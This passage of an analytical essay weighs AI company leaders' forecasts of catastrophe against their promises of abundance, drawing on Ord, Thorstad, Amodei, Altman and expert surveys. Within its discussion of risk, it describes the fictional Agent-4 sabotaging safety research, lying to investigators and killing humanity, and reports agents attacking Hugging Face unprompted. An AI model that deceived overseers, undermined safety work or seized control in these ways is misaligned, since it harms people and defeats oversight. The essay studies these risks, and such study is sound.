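If the argument succeeded, it would not support the reconciling claim. There would be two peaks, but a Common-sense utopia would be in the lower one, along with extinction. The upper peak would contain only civilisations devoted to valorium, a future that no head of an AI company has promised the public.

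### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if one of these arguments is right about a single society, the future may contain many societies. MacAskill and Assadi think groups with different values might divide up space, and that each might be able to defend its own stars indefinitely because the distances are so great. If the groups that use resources best control 40% of them, the future would have about 40% of the possible value.

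The result is then likely to be mixed, as it is when several superintelligences share power. If four equal groups each have an independent 30% chance of using their share in the best way, and any other use is worth nothing, there is about a 75% chance that the future will be worth a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the maximum.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that dividing space among vast numbers of groups would have the opposite effect. With ten thousand independent groups and the same 30% chance, the total would almost always be between 29% and 31% of the maximum. Surviving futures would again have nearly the same value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. But groups that grew out of a few founding nations or companies would probably share many values, so the total could still vary widely.

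Uncertainty about which theory is right also raises the probability of middling outcomes. Someone who can't choose between a two-peaked theory and a flatter one should average their forecasts, like the new employee torn between her company's pessimists and optimists. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* compares this to averaging a two-peaked distribution with a normal one.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is "too quick" as an argument about what to do. If the best futures would be far better under the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories might deserve more weight in a decision than their probability suggests. But weighting theories by their stakes can let a very unlikely one dominate the decision. Suppose a person gives 90% probability to the view that the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, 9% to a thousand times, and 0.1% to ten billion times. Those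 views contribute 9, 90 and 10 million to her average. A forecast, however, should reflect probability and not stakes. If she measures each future against the best one that the same theory allows, averaging does move some of her probability to middling outcomes.

### A narrow target

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces a series of essays, MacAskill (2025) guesses that survival would probably bring only a small fraction of the value the future could have had. *No Easy Eutopia*, from the same series, contains the main argument that a very good future is a narrow target. In it, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%.

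They measure the value of a future by comparing gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50:50 gamble between eutopia and early extinction is better than a guarantee of that other future. They acknowledge that their conclusion then looks strange, because it implies that a 60:40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than many futures that seem wonderful.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every future that avoids catastrophe would be very good, because one serious mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent world without its inhabitants noticing. For most of history, many people saw nothing wrong with slavery. A rich future society might contain enormous numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them as property. Or it might give them full voting rights and so hand them control of everything, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter.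 Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which choice is right, but they worry that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

One toy model treats a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 48%. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 59%, but if one of those scores falls to 0.1, the value falls to under 7%. The resulting distribution peaks near zero and thins out toward higher values, with no second peak for good futures.

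Most of that result comes from multiplying the five factors. If the value were their average, the typical future would be worth 50%, and one low score could lower the value by at most a fifth of the maximum. A society wise enough to make one of these decisions well might also be more likely to get the others right, which would put more futures near the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model as too optimistic, because factors that never fall below zero leave out futures that are worse than nothing.

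### Cures and wealth for people on Earth

Apart from Altman's remark about space probes, company leaders rarely promise anything so vast, and benefits such as a cure for cancer don't require other galaxies. The table compares how people would fare in several futures with how valuable those futures would be if value keeps growing in proportion to the resources that people use well. It uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect.

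| Future | How people's lives go | Share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone is dead | None |
| A world much like today's | Some well, some badly | Far below one 20-billionth |
| Common-sense utopia around the Sun | Wonderfully | Far below one 20-billionth |
| Ideal society across the Milky Way | Wonderfully | About one 20-billionth |
| Ideal society across every reachable galaxy | Wonderfully | Nearly all |

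A common-sense utopia would give the people living in it everything the leaders promised and more, but on a cosmic scale its value would be almost indistinguishable from that of extinction. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

A single forecast can therefore have two peaks on the human scale and one on the cosmic scale. Suppose a leader gives catastrophe 25%, middle outcomes 5% and abundance 70%, and only 2 of those 70 points go to futures close to the best possible. Then 95% of the probability lies near the two ends of the scale for how people's lives go, but 98% lies near the bottom of the scale for how close the future comes to the best use of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill could be right about the universe, and the leader could still sincerely say that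 AI will probably make life wonderful.

The human scale leaves out anyone who isn't human. If AI companies ran billions of conscious systems as unpaid labour, people might receive all the cures and wealth the companies had promised in a world that was, on the whole, horrible. A company leader who expected that world and thought it horrible could hardly be sincere in saying that things would go well.

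### Plenty for whom?

The defence also requires the benefits to reach most people, because abundance includes wealth that is *widely shared*. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the richest 1% receive 20 and everyone else 80. AI then raises output to 1,000, so average income rises tenfold. If the richest 1% take 80% of the new output, everyone else receives 200, two and a half times as much as before. If they take 95%, everyone else receives 50 and is worse off than before.

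The share that goes to the top could fall between these figures or outside them. So a forecaster who is sure that AI will multiply output by ten, but has no idea who will receive the gains, should expect a wide range of possible results for ordinary people. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine inequality in health and lifespan, with some people living short natural lives while others live extraordinarily long ones. They fear that whoever first reaches the resources of space might keep them.

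Concentrated power widens the range of outcomes further. MacAskill and Assadi argue that a permanent dictator's society could be anything from the worst possible to the best. This holds on the human scale as well as the cosmic one. A ruler could give medicine and a pension to everyone, only to supporters, or to nobody. People who depend on the ruler's goodwill may live well for a time, but they would have no way to keep what they had if the ruler changed his mind.

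MacAskill and Assadi recommend spreading power among the institutions that govern advanced AI, so that no single country or company dominates. The companies whose leaders promise abundance are the most likely to gain such dominance, so listeners have some reason to ask how each leader thinks power would be shared. Amodei himself raised a related problem when he doubted that liberal democracy would prevail.

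Suppose his 75% for things going "really, really well" covers every future in which AI cures most diseases and greatly increases total wealth. If a third of those futures left nearly all the wealth with a few people, the chance of abundance would fall to 50% and the chance of a middle outcome would rise from zero to 25%, the same as the chance of the bad outcomes he warns about.

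## A dangerous period followed by plenty

Leaders of AI companies sometimes describe a dangerous period that the world must go through before it reaches plenty. A warning about the next ten years can then be consistent with a promise about the next hundred, just as a couple renovating a house can expect six months of dust and quarrels followed by many years in a much better home. This sequential story differs from a two-peaked forecast, in which the world ends up with either catastrophe or abundance.

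A forecast of danger followed by plenty is simplest when people can recover from the danger. Suppose a forecaster is 100% certain that AI will put half of all office workers out of a job in the 2030s, and also 100% certain that everyone will be rich and healthy by 2060. Her forecast for 2060 has a single peak, even though she gives both a warning and a promise.

Humanity can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control, though. Anyone who warns of such a catastrophe and promises plenty afterwards must mean that humanity might or might not get through the danger. The probabilities of these two outcomes must add up to 100%. If someone thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone dies in the 2030s, they can give at most a 75% chance to plenty in the 2060s.

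### From Sagan to Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan did much to popularise the idea. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined creatures on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Philosophers now use his phrase for the *time of perils hypothesis*, the claim that humanity faces unusually high risk for a limited period, after which the risk falls to a low level.

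Derek Parfit described a similar period in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) and called it the "hinge of history". He wrote that if people act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive time, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

Another philosopher, Toby Ord, estimated the danger in *The Precipice* (2020). The title is his name for the period that began with the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. He estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The largest single source of risk was AI that doesn't share human aims, at one in ten. He put the risk from all natural disasters together at about one in 10,000 per century.

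Ord argued that humanity can't live with so much risk for long, and will either reduce it or destroy itself. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years. This is a good reason to think the dangerous period will end, but it would also end if everyone died, so the argument gives no reason to expect plenty.

### Amodei's rite of passage

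Amodei opens his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer, who may represent humanity to an alien civilisation, what one question she would put to the aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks AI is taking humanity into that stage, which he calls a rite of passage. He describes his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as a dream of a civilisation that has reached adulthood. The two essays are about different periods, so the warnings in one don't contradict the optimism in the other.

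He explains the danger by asking readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would worry that the country might have hostile aims, that terrorists might hire its citizens, or that a dictator might control it. Even if the country were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment elsewhere, and rapid change could bring unforeseen dangers.

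People could survive some of these dangers and still face them in the years of plenty. Amodei can imagine AI leading to personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars, and he worries that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy.

He nevertheless says that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and that there is "a hugely better world on the other side". Part of his confidence seems to come from his view of how AI systems go wrong. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power, because he thinks it mistakes a vague theory about incentives for proof. He expects stranger faults. For example, a system might conclude that it was in a video game whose goal was to defeat all other players, and so exterminate humanity. Engineers could find and fix such faults one by one, but they could do much less about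 a danger inherent in intelligence.

Reducing one danger can increase another. Amodei writes that autocracies may overtake democracies that take their time over safety. The AI tools that democracies need to resist autocracies could create tyranny at home, and an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. The total risk during this period therefore depends partly on how well people balance the dangers, as well as on how hard they work against each one.

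### An extra year or two

In the January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought only a slight moderation was possible, in which democracies denied autocracies advanced chips and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September he had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities.

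He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

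Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it.

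Whether delay makes a dangerous period safer depends on the kind of risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished a *state risk*, which people face for as long as they stay in some condition, from a *step risk*, which they face when they make a particular change. Soldiers crossing a field under shellfire face a state risk and should hurry, while a climber about to jump a crevasse faces a step risk and should check the rope first.

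Suppose the passage lasts ten years and has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the yearly risk r is constant, then

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.75, so r = 1 − 0.75^(1/10), or about 2.8%.

Two more years at that rate would raise the total risk to about 29%. The delay would lower the total risk only if people used it to bring the yearly rate below about 2.4%. If they halved the rate, the risk over all twelve years would be about 16%. But if most of the danger comes from one step, such as leaving AI to design its own successors, waiting adds little risk and gives people time to prepare. Amodei seems to have a step in mind, since he wants the extra time before models become critical. The danger he sees from authoritarian rivals is more like a state risk, because it lasts as long as the race does.

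In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but still thought that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and that the right choices can make it "very small", though never zero. He therefore rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, his 25% estimate is partly a forecast of how well companies and governments will behave.

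Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubted that researchers were only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. The United States' lead over China is far too short for the delay he thinks necessary, so he expects an international agreement will be needed. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

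Mowshowitz, who also wants more caution, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, but doesn't argue this "so much as assert it". The complaint matters because slowing down for a year or two helps only if the work of preparing takes about that long. If it takes fifteen years, companies that slow down for two will still take the dangerous step unprepared.

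### Altman's uneventful passage

Altman has also described a transition to abundance, but made it sound hardly dangerous. In June 2025 he announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". The *singularity* is the time when technology surpasses human abilities. Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people went on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He thought that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that exponential progress is one smooth curve, though it looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back.

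The essay does mention risks. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to "go really wrong", and he noted that a small misalignment in a system that hundreds of millions of people use could do a lot of harm. He also made solving alignment the first of two steps, before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. Nothing in the essay resembles his warning of "lights out for all of us" in a 2023 interview, so a reader would learn that alignment needed solving but not that failing to solve it might kill everyone.

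Altman's point about the smooth curve is mostly about how change feels, and smooth change can still end in sudden disaster. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

Altman ended his 2025 essay with the hope that humanity would pass "uneventfully through superintelligence". Fortune reported that in July 2026 he said he was thinking about what came next for the first time in more than a decade. But that September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Someone who expected an uneventful passage would have little reason to slow down. Either he had become more worried since writing the essay, or he had left some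 of his worry out of it.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that splits into two versions at a committee's vote. An invented American company, OpenBrain, finds that its best AI system, Agent-4, appears to be sabotaging the research meant to keep AI safe. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. It votes 6–4 to continue in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

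In the version where they continue, plenty arrives before catastrophe. By late 2029, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who have lost their jobs to machines receive a luxurious income. To most of them, researchers seem to have solved alignment. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to make more room for its factories.

Company leaders in that world would have been right both to promise cures within a few years and to warn of extinction. People there who took their health and wealth as signs that the danger was over would have been mistaken. In *AI 2027*, their last plausible chance of controlling their future comes in December 2027, during a holiday season of "incredible optimism".

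In the slowdown version, the engineers stop copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut the system down and build a weaker one whose reasoning they can read. The new system makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot without the engineers noticing, and they use what they learn from it to build an aligned successor.

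By then the leading American companies have merged into one project, under a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials. In their introduction to a video about the same team's later work, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. If they are right, neither ending clearly leads to abundance. The ending in which humans survive might be a lasting middle outcome, or a catastrophe if the committee's control were severe enough.

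The two endings are not necessarily equally likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the darker one first, then added the second to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same premises. They have since written a scenario of what they think should happen, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes companies in several countries developing AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox write, the plan involves economic growth "roughly doubling every year". People would get much of the plenty during the dangerous period, which weakens the case for hurrying through it.

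### How far the risk has to fall

With a 25% risk of catastrophe over ten years, most worlds would survive the decade, but only 5.6% would survive a century if the same yearly risk of 2.8% continued. The table assumes a 25% risk in the first decade and shows how many worlds would survive with different yearly risks after that.

| Yearly risk after the first decade | Survive 100 years from now | Survive 1,000 years from now |
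|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (no fall) | 5.6% | Almost none |
| 1% | 30% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 68% |

The yearly risk has to fall to 0.01%, nearly 300 times lower than in the first decade, for about 68% of worlds to survive the next thousand years. That is still around a hundred times Ord's estimate of the natural risk. If the risk fell only tenfold, fewer than 5% of worlds would survive that long.

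How far the risk must fall depends on what a speaker promises. A promise to cure most cancers by 2036 requires only that people survive until then and that the medicine works, but a promise of lasting plenty requires the risk to fall sharply and stay low. A claim that the risk will be "very small" is therefore hard to assess unless the speaker gives a period of time.

The risk might fall partly because the most dangerous possibilities would show up early. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that alignment is extremely hard, in which case each decade has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise there is no danger. The risk in the first decade is 25%. People who survive it have some evidence that alignment is easy, so their risk is about 8% for the second decade and, if they survive that too, about 2% for the third. The risk falls even though nobody has made AI safer. But surviving would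 be much less reassuring if each new generation of AI brought a new danger of the same kind.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people accept the time of perils hypothesis too easily. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows how much depends on it. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each has the same risk r of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

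v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With Ord's risk of one in six, that comes to five centuries' worth of value. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise it to six. The gain is exactly one century's worth whatever the value of r, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but also less of a future to save.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 1% per century after this one, removing this century's risk would be worth about 17 centuries. If it fell to 0.01% per century, the gain would be about 1,700 centuries. Thorstad thinks it is hard to believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, unless the risk soon drops to a very low level. A company leader who warns of high risk and promises plenty for generations faces the same problem.

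Writers such as Sagan and Ord suggest that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. Thorstad objects that this may explain why the risk is high now, but not why it should fall. For the risk to fall, wisdom would have to catch up, but technology may keep moving ahead.

Better institutions might close the gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) offers a reason to expect them. In its model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have. Thorstad replies that the model ties risk to how much people consume. That fits climate change fairly well, but the dangers of AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology, which a richer society may develop faster. The reply seems fair, although governments can restrict dangerous research as well as dangerous consumption. The harder problem is that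 they would have to keep doing so for centuries, with very few failures.

Parfit's hope of spreading through the galaxy suggests another way the risk could fall. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But if a single hostile superintelligence had a 10% chance of appearing and could reach every settlement, ten settlements would be no safer than one. Space settlement would therefore protect people much better against asteroids than against the danger AI leaders warn about, and it would take far longer than a decade.

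Aligned AI is the most promising way to reduce the risk, because it might do so greatly and quickly. A superintelligence that people could trust might detect plagues early, stop rogue systems and help keep the peace. It seems odd to believe that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone but never powerful enough to protect them. Amodei thinks that well-directed AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

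Still, Amodei himself warns that a small fraction of misaligned systems might exploit technologies that favour attack over defence, so that good systems couldn't always stop them. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI is unlikely to improve itself as explosively as some expect, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Amodei's report that AI is already speeding up its own development counts somewhat against this, though an early acceleration could still slow down. If Thorstad is right, AI may be both less dangerous than AI leaders think and less likely to end all the other dangers.

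### Whether there is a far side

Calling the transition to superintelligence a "passage" suggests that a stable, safe stage follows it, but no human has been through this transition and nobody knows whether one does. In a traditional rite of passage, by contrast, adults who have been through the ordeal arrange it for the young, and nearly everyone comes out as an adult. Adolescence is similar, since most teenagers grow up without having to work out how.

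In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines the same test on thousands of worlds and calls thinking machines the "hardest and final challenge". But he also lists dangers that could arise after people have solved the earlier ones. Attempts to make humans smarter might make them unstable or hungry for power. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions. People might let AI systems tell them what to do at every moment, and so lead lives that are good in some ways but have no freedom.

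He hopes people could use trustworthy AI to prevent such problems, but says this isn't guaranteed. If humanity had to get through three passages, each with a 75% chance of success, it would have only a 42% chance of getting through all three.

Keeping the risk low for centuries may also be dangerous. To hold it at 0.01% a year, someone or something would have to be able to stop any small group, anywhere, from releasing a plague or building a dangerous AI. That would take power on the scale of MacAskill and Assadi's world government, with the same danger of permanent authoritarian control.

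Amodei ends with an appeal to humanity's character. He writes that people find the strength and wisdom to prevail when circumstances are darkest, "seemingly at the last minute". A writer on LessWrong, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, compares this plan to the fictional escapes of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. Humanity's own record of escapes may also be misleading, because a species that had failed to escape wouldn't be here to examine its record. This effect is called an *anthropic shadow*, although another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts that it is real. The astronomer in *Contact* would have a similar problem, because she could put her question only to aliens who had survived, and they might not know how many others had done the same things and died.

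## What surveys and market prices show about the shape of beliefs

Musk and Amodei leave almost no probability for middle outcomes, but two executives are a tiny sample. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish AI research, most of whom have no AI company to promote. One of the survey questions covers the whole range of outcomes, not just the worst.

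In the best-documented round, held in October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They were asked to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls *high-level machine intelligence*. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good", such as people's lives quickly getting much better, to "extremely bad", such as everyone dying. Their forecasts therefore leave out the chance that nobody builds such machines. The forecasts are also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

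The table combines the 2023 results from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* with the 2016 medians from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2022 averages from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

| Long-run effect | 2016 median | 2023 median | 2022 average | 2023 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
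| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| *The three middle outcomes together* | | | *61%* | *68%* |

The average forecast from the 2023 round has a single peak, at "on balance good", and gives more than two-thirds of the probability to outcomes between the two extremes. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the averages moved slightly away from the extremes.

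The researchers' answers fit the first premise of the reconciling claim (that the speaker takes both extremes seriously) much better than the second. In 2023, 64% of them gave some probability to both extremes, and AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents could sincerely say, as Amodei and Musk do, that AI will probably turn out well but could be a disaster. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave the best outcome at least a 5% chance.

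"Some probability" could be as little as 1%, though. The remaining 36% ruled out at least one extreme altogether, so the reconciling claim's first premise, that a person considers both extremes possible, is false for them.

### What medians and averages hide

The median for each outcome is the middle answer when all the answers for that outcome are ranked. A different person can give the middle answer for each outcome, so the list of medians may match nobody's forecast. The 2023 medians add up to only 75%.

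Averages add up to 100%, but like medians, they can hide the shape of individual forecasts. Suppose three people fill in the form. The first gives every outcome 20%. The second gives 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40%, with a peak at each end, and the third gives 0, 30, 40, 30 and 0%, with one peak in the centre. The median and the average are both 20% for every outcome, the same as if all three people had given the flat forecast.

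A few very worried people can also raise an average without affecting the median. In 2022 the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the average was 14%. AI Impacts found that 9% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016. That 9% accounts for at least 4.5 of the average's 14 percentage points. Some of their forecasts may have had only one peak, because they expected disaster and little else.

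Only individual answers can show how many forecasts had two peaks. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, charted the answers of 355 researchers from the first survey, with one column for each person. The 2023 article has a similar chart of 800 randomly chosen answers, which range from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, but its main text doesn't give the number with two peaks. The anonymised answers are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for working with them. Anyone could therefore count the two-peaked forecasts, after deciding how little probability a forecast must give to middling outcomes to qualify.

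The averages do set an upper limit. Let q be the share of respondents who left 10% or less for the three middle outcomes. Even if everyone else put all their probability there, the average for the middle could be no higher than

10% × q + 100% × (1 − q).

The actual average was 68%, so q can't be more than about 36%. The true share must be lower, because this limit assumes that everyone else gave no probability to either extreme. The 36% also includes people who put nearly everything on one extreme and so had a single peak. Forecasters with two peaks and an almost empty middle were therefore a minority in 2023, and probably a fairly small one.

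### How the form affects the answers

Respondents to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. Those asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave an average answer of 16.2%.

The 9% average for "extremely bad" should have been the higher figure, because extinction is only one way for things to go extremely badly, and people answering the five-outcome question also had to assume that very capable machines would arrive. The median was 5% for both questions, so the gap between the averages comes mostly from the people who gave large numbers.

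A likely explanation is that people tend to put something in every box on a form. A person with no idea what to expect might give each of five boxes 20%, which would put 60% in the middle three, close to the actual 68%. So the five-outcome question may overstate how much researchers expect middling futures. A question with a single box for doom may have the opposite effect, since it draws attention to one frightening possibility. The researchers didn't fill in the five boxes evenly, though, because on average they gave "on balance good" about three times as much probability as "extremely bad".

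Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Wording probably affects AI researchers less, since they work with numbers and know the subject.

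O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the whole approach. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and argue that it treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction reveals very little about how varied or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and doesn't accommodate people who think about risk in other terms.

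Their own survey, in the summer of 2024, drew 4,260 usable responses. In answer to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 87% said the benefits were at least as great.

These results fit a forecast concentrated on middle outcomes, but they don't conflict with the AI Impacts figures. The question allowed only one answer, so the responses couldn't show a second peak. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance could still have named misinformation as their greatest worry, because misinformation is happening now.

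AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that four differently worded questions about extinction-like outcomes got similar median answers. This is a good reply to the suspicion that one badly phrased question produced the result, but it doesn't answer O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper complaint, because all four questions asked for a probability. The complaint that the method hides disagreement seems overstated, though, for the five-outcome question, which produced forecasts of nearly every kind.

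O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and others that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. This result fits two-peaked forecasts, but it fits equally well with expecting great benefits and great harms together, which is a forecast of middle outcomes. Bao and colleagues would have had to ask whether the benefits and harms would occur in the same future to distinguish between the two.

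### More recent surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that about 10% of the researchers contacted replied and that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

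Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" is higher than the extinction estimates of about three-quarters of these researchers, although he may have meant a broader event. Portfolio's account has no figures for the five-outcome question, so the higher estimates of extinction don't show whether the probability given to middling outcomes fell as well. The extra probability could have come from those outcomes or from abundance.

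The same researchers worried most about harms that people would survive. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Concern can reflect a harm's likelihood as well as its severity, so these percentages can't be turned into a forecast. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The survey therefore partly misses the people whose beliefs it would be most natural to compare with those of their chief executives.

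A three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025 used *catastrophe* in a much milder sense, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses on that scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things went on as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that they spread their probability over both the most severe harms and moderate ones. Most of what they feared would leave humanity alive and in charge, so it belongs in the middle of the range of outcomes.

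In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels what overall effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. Each person chose one answer, so someone who gave utopia a 60% chance and extinction a 40% chance might have chosen the same answer as someone who was sure of a modest improvement.

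In another question, the institute asked experts for probabilities about the size of AI's effect by 2040, but not about whether it would be good or bad. The question used a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves about 30% for the lower levels. They therefore saw roughly a two-in-three chance that AI in 2040 would matter no more than electricity did.

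These answers are relevant to the argument that AI's power widens the range of outcomes. If catastrophe or abundance requires an effect as large as agriculture's, the experts' forecast implies a combined chance of at most 35% for the two extremes by 2040. But the experts had raised their estimates since the previous summer, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, so a forecast for 2060 might be quite different.

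### The same balance with a fuller middle

The average AI researcher in 2023 and Amodei in 2025 held surprisingly similar views of how likely the best outcome is relative to the worst. The researchers gave 23% to the best outcome and 9% to the worst, a split of about 72 to 28. Amodei's split is 75 to 25, and Musk's is 80 to 20. The leaders differ from the researchers mainly in leaving out the middle outcomes, to which the researchers gave the other 68%.

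The comparison is rough, because it divides one average by another, and in 2022 the worst outcome had a larger share of the two extremes, about 37%. Amodei and Musk may also have been thinking of something far more powerful than the machines assumed in the survey, which outperform human workers at every task. In 2023 the median respondent thought there was a 10% chance that vastly superhuman machines would exist within two years of those machines, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who expects AI to stay near the human level for decades has less reason to expect an extreme outcome.

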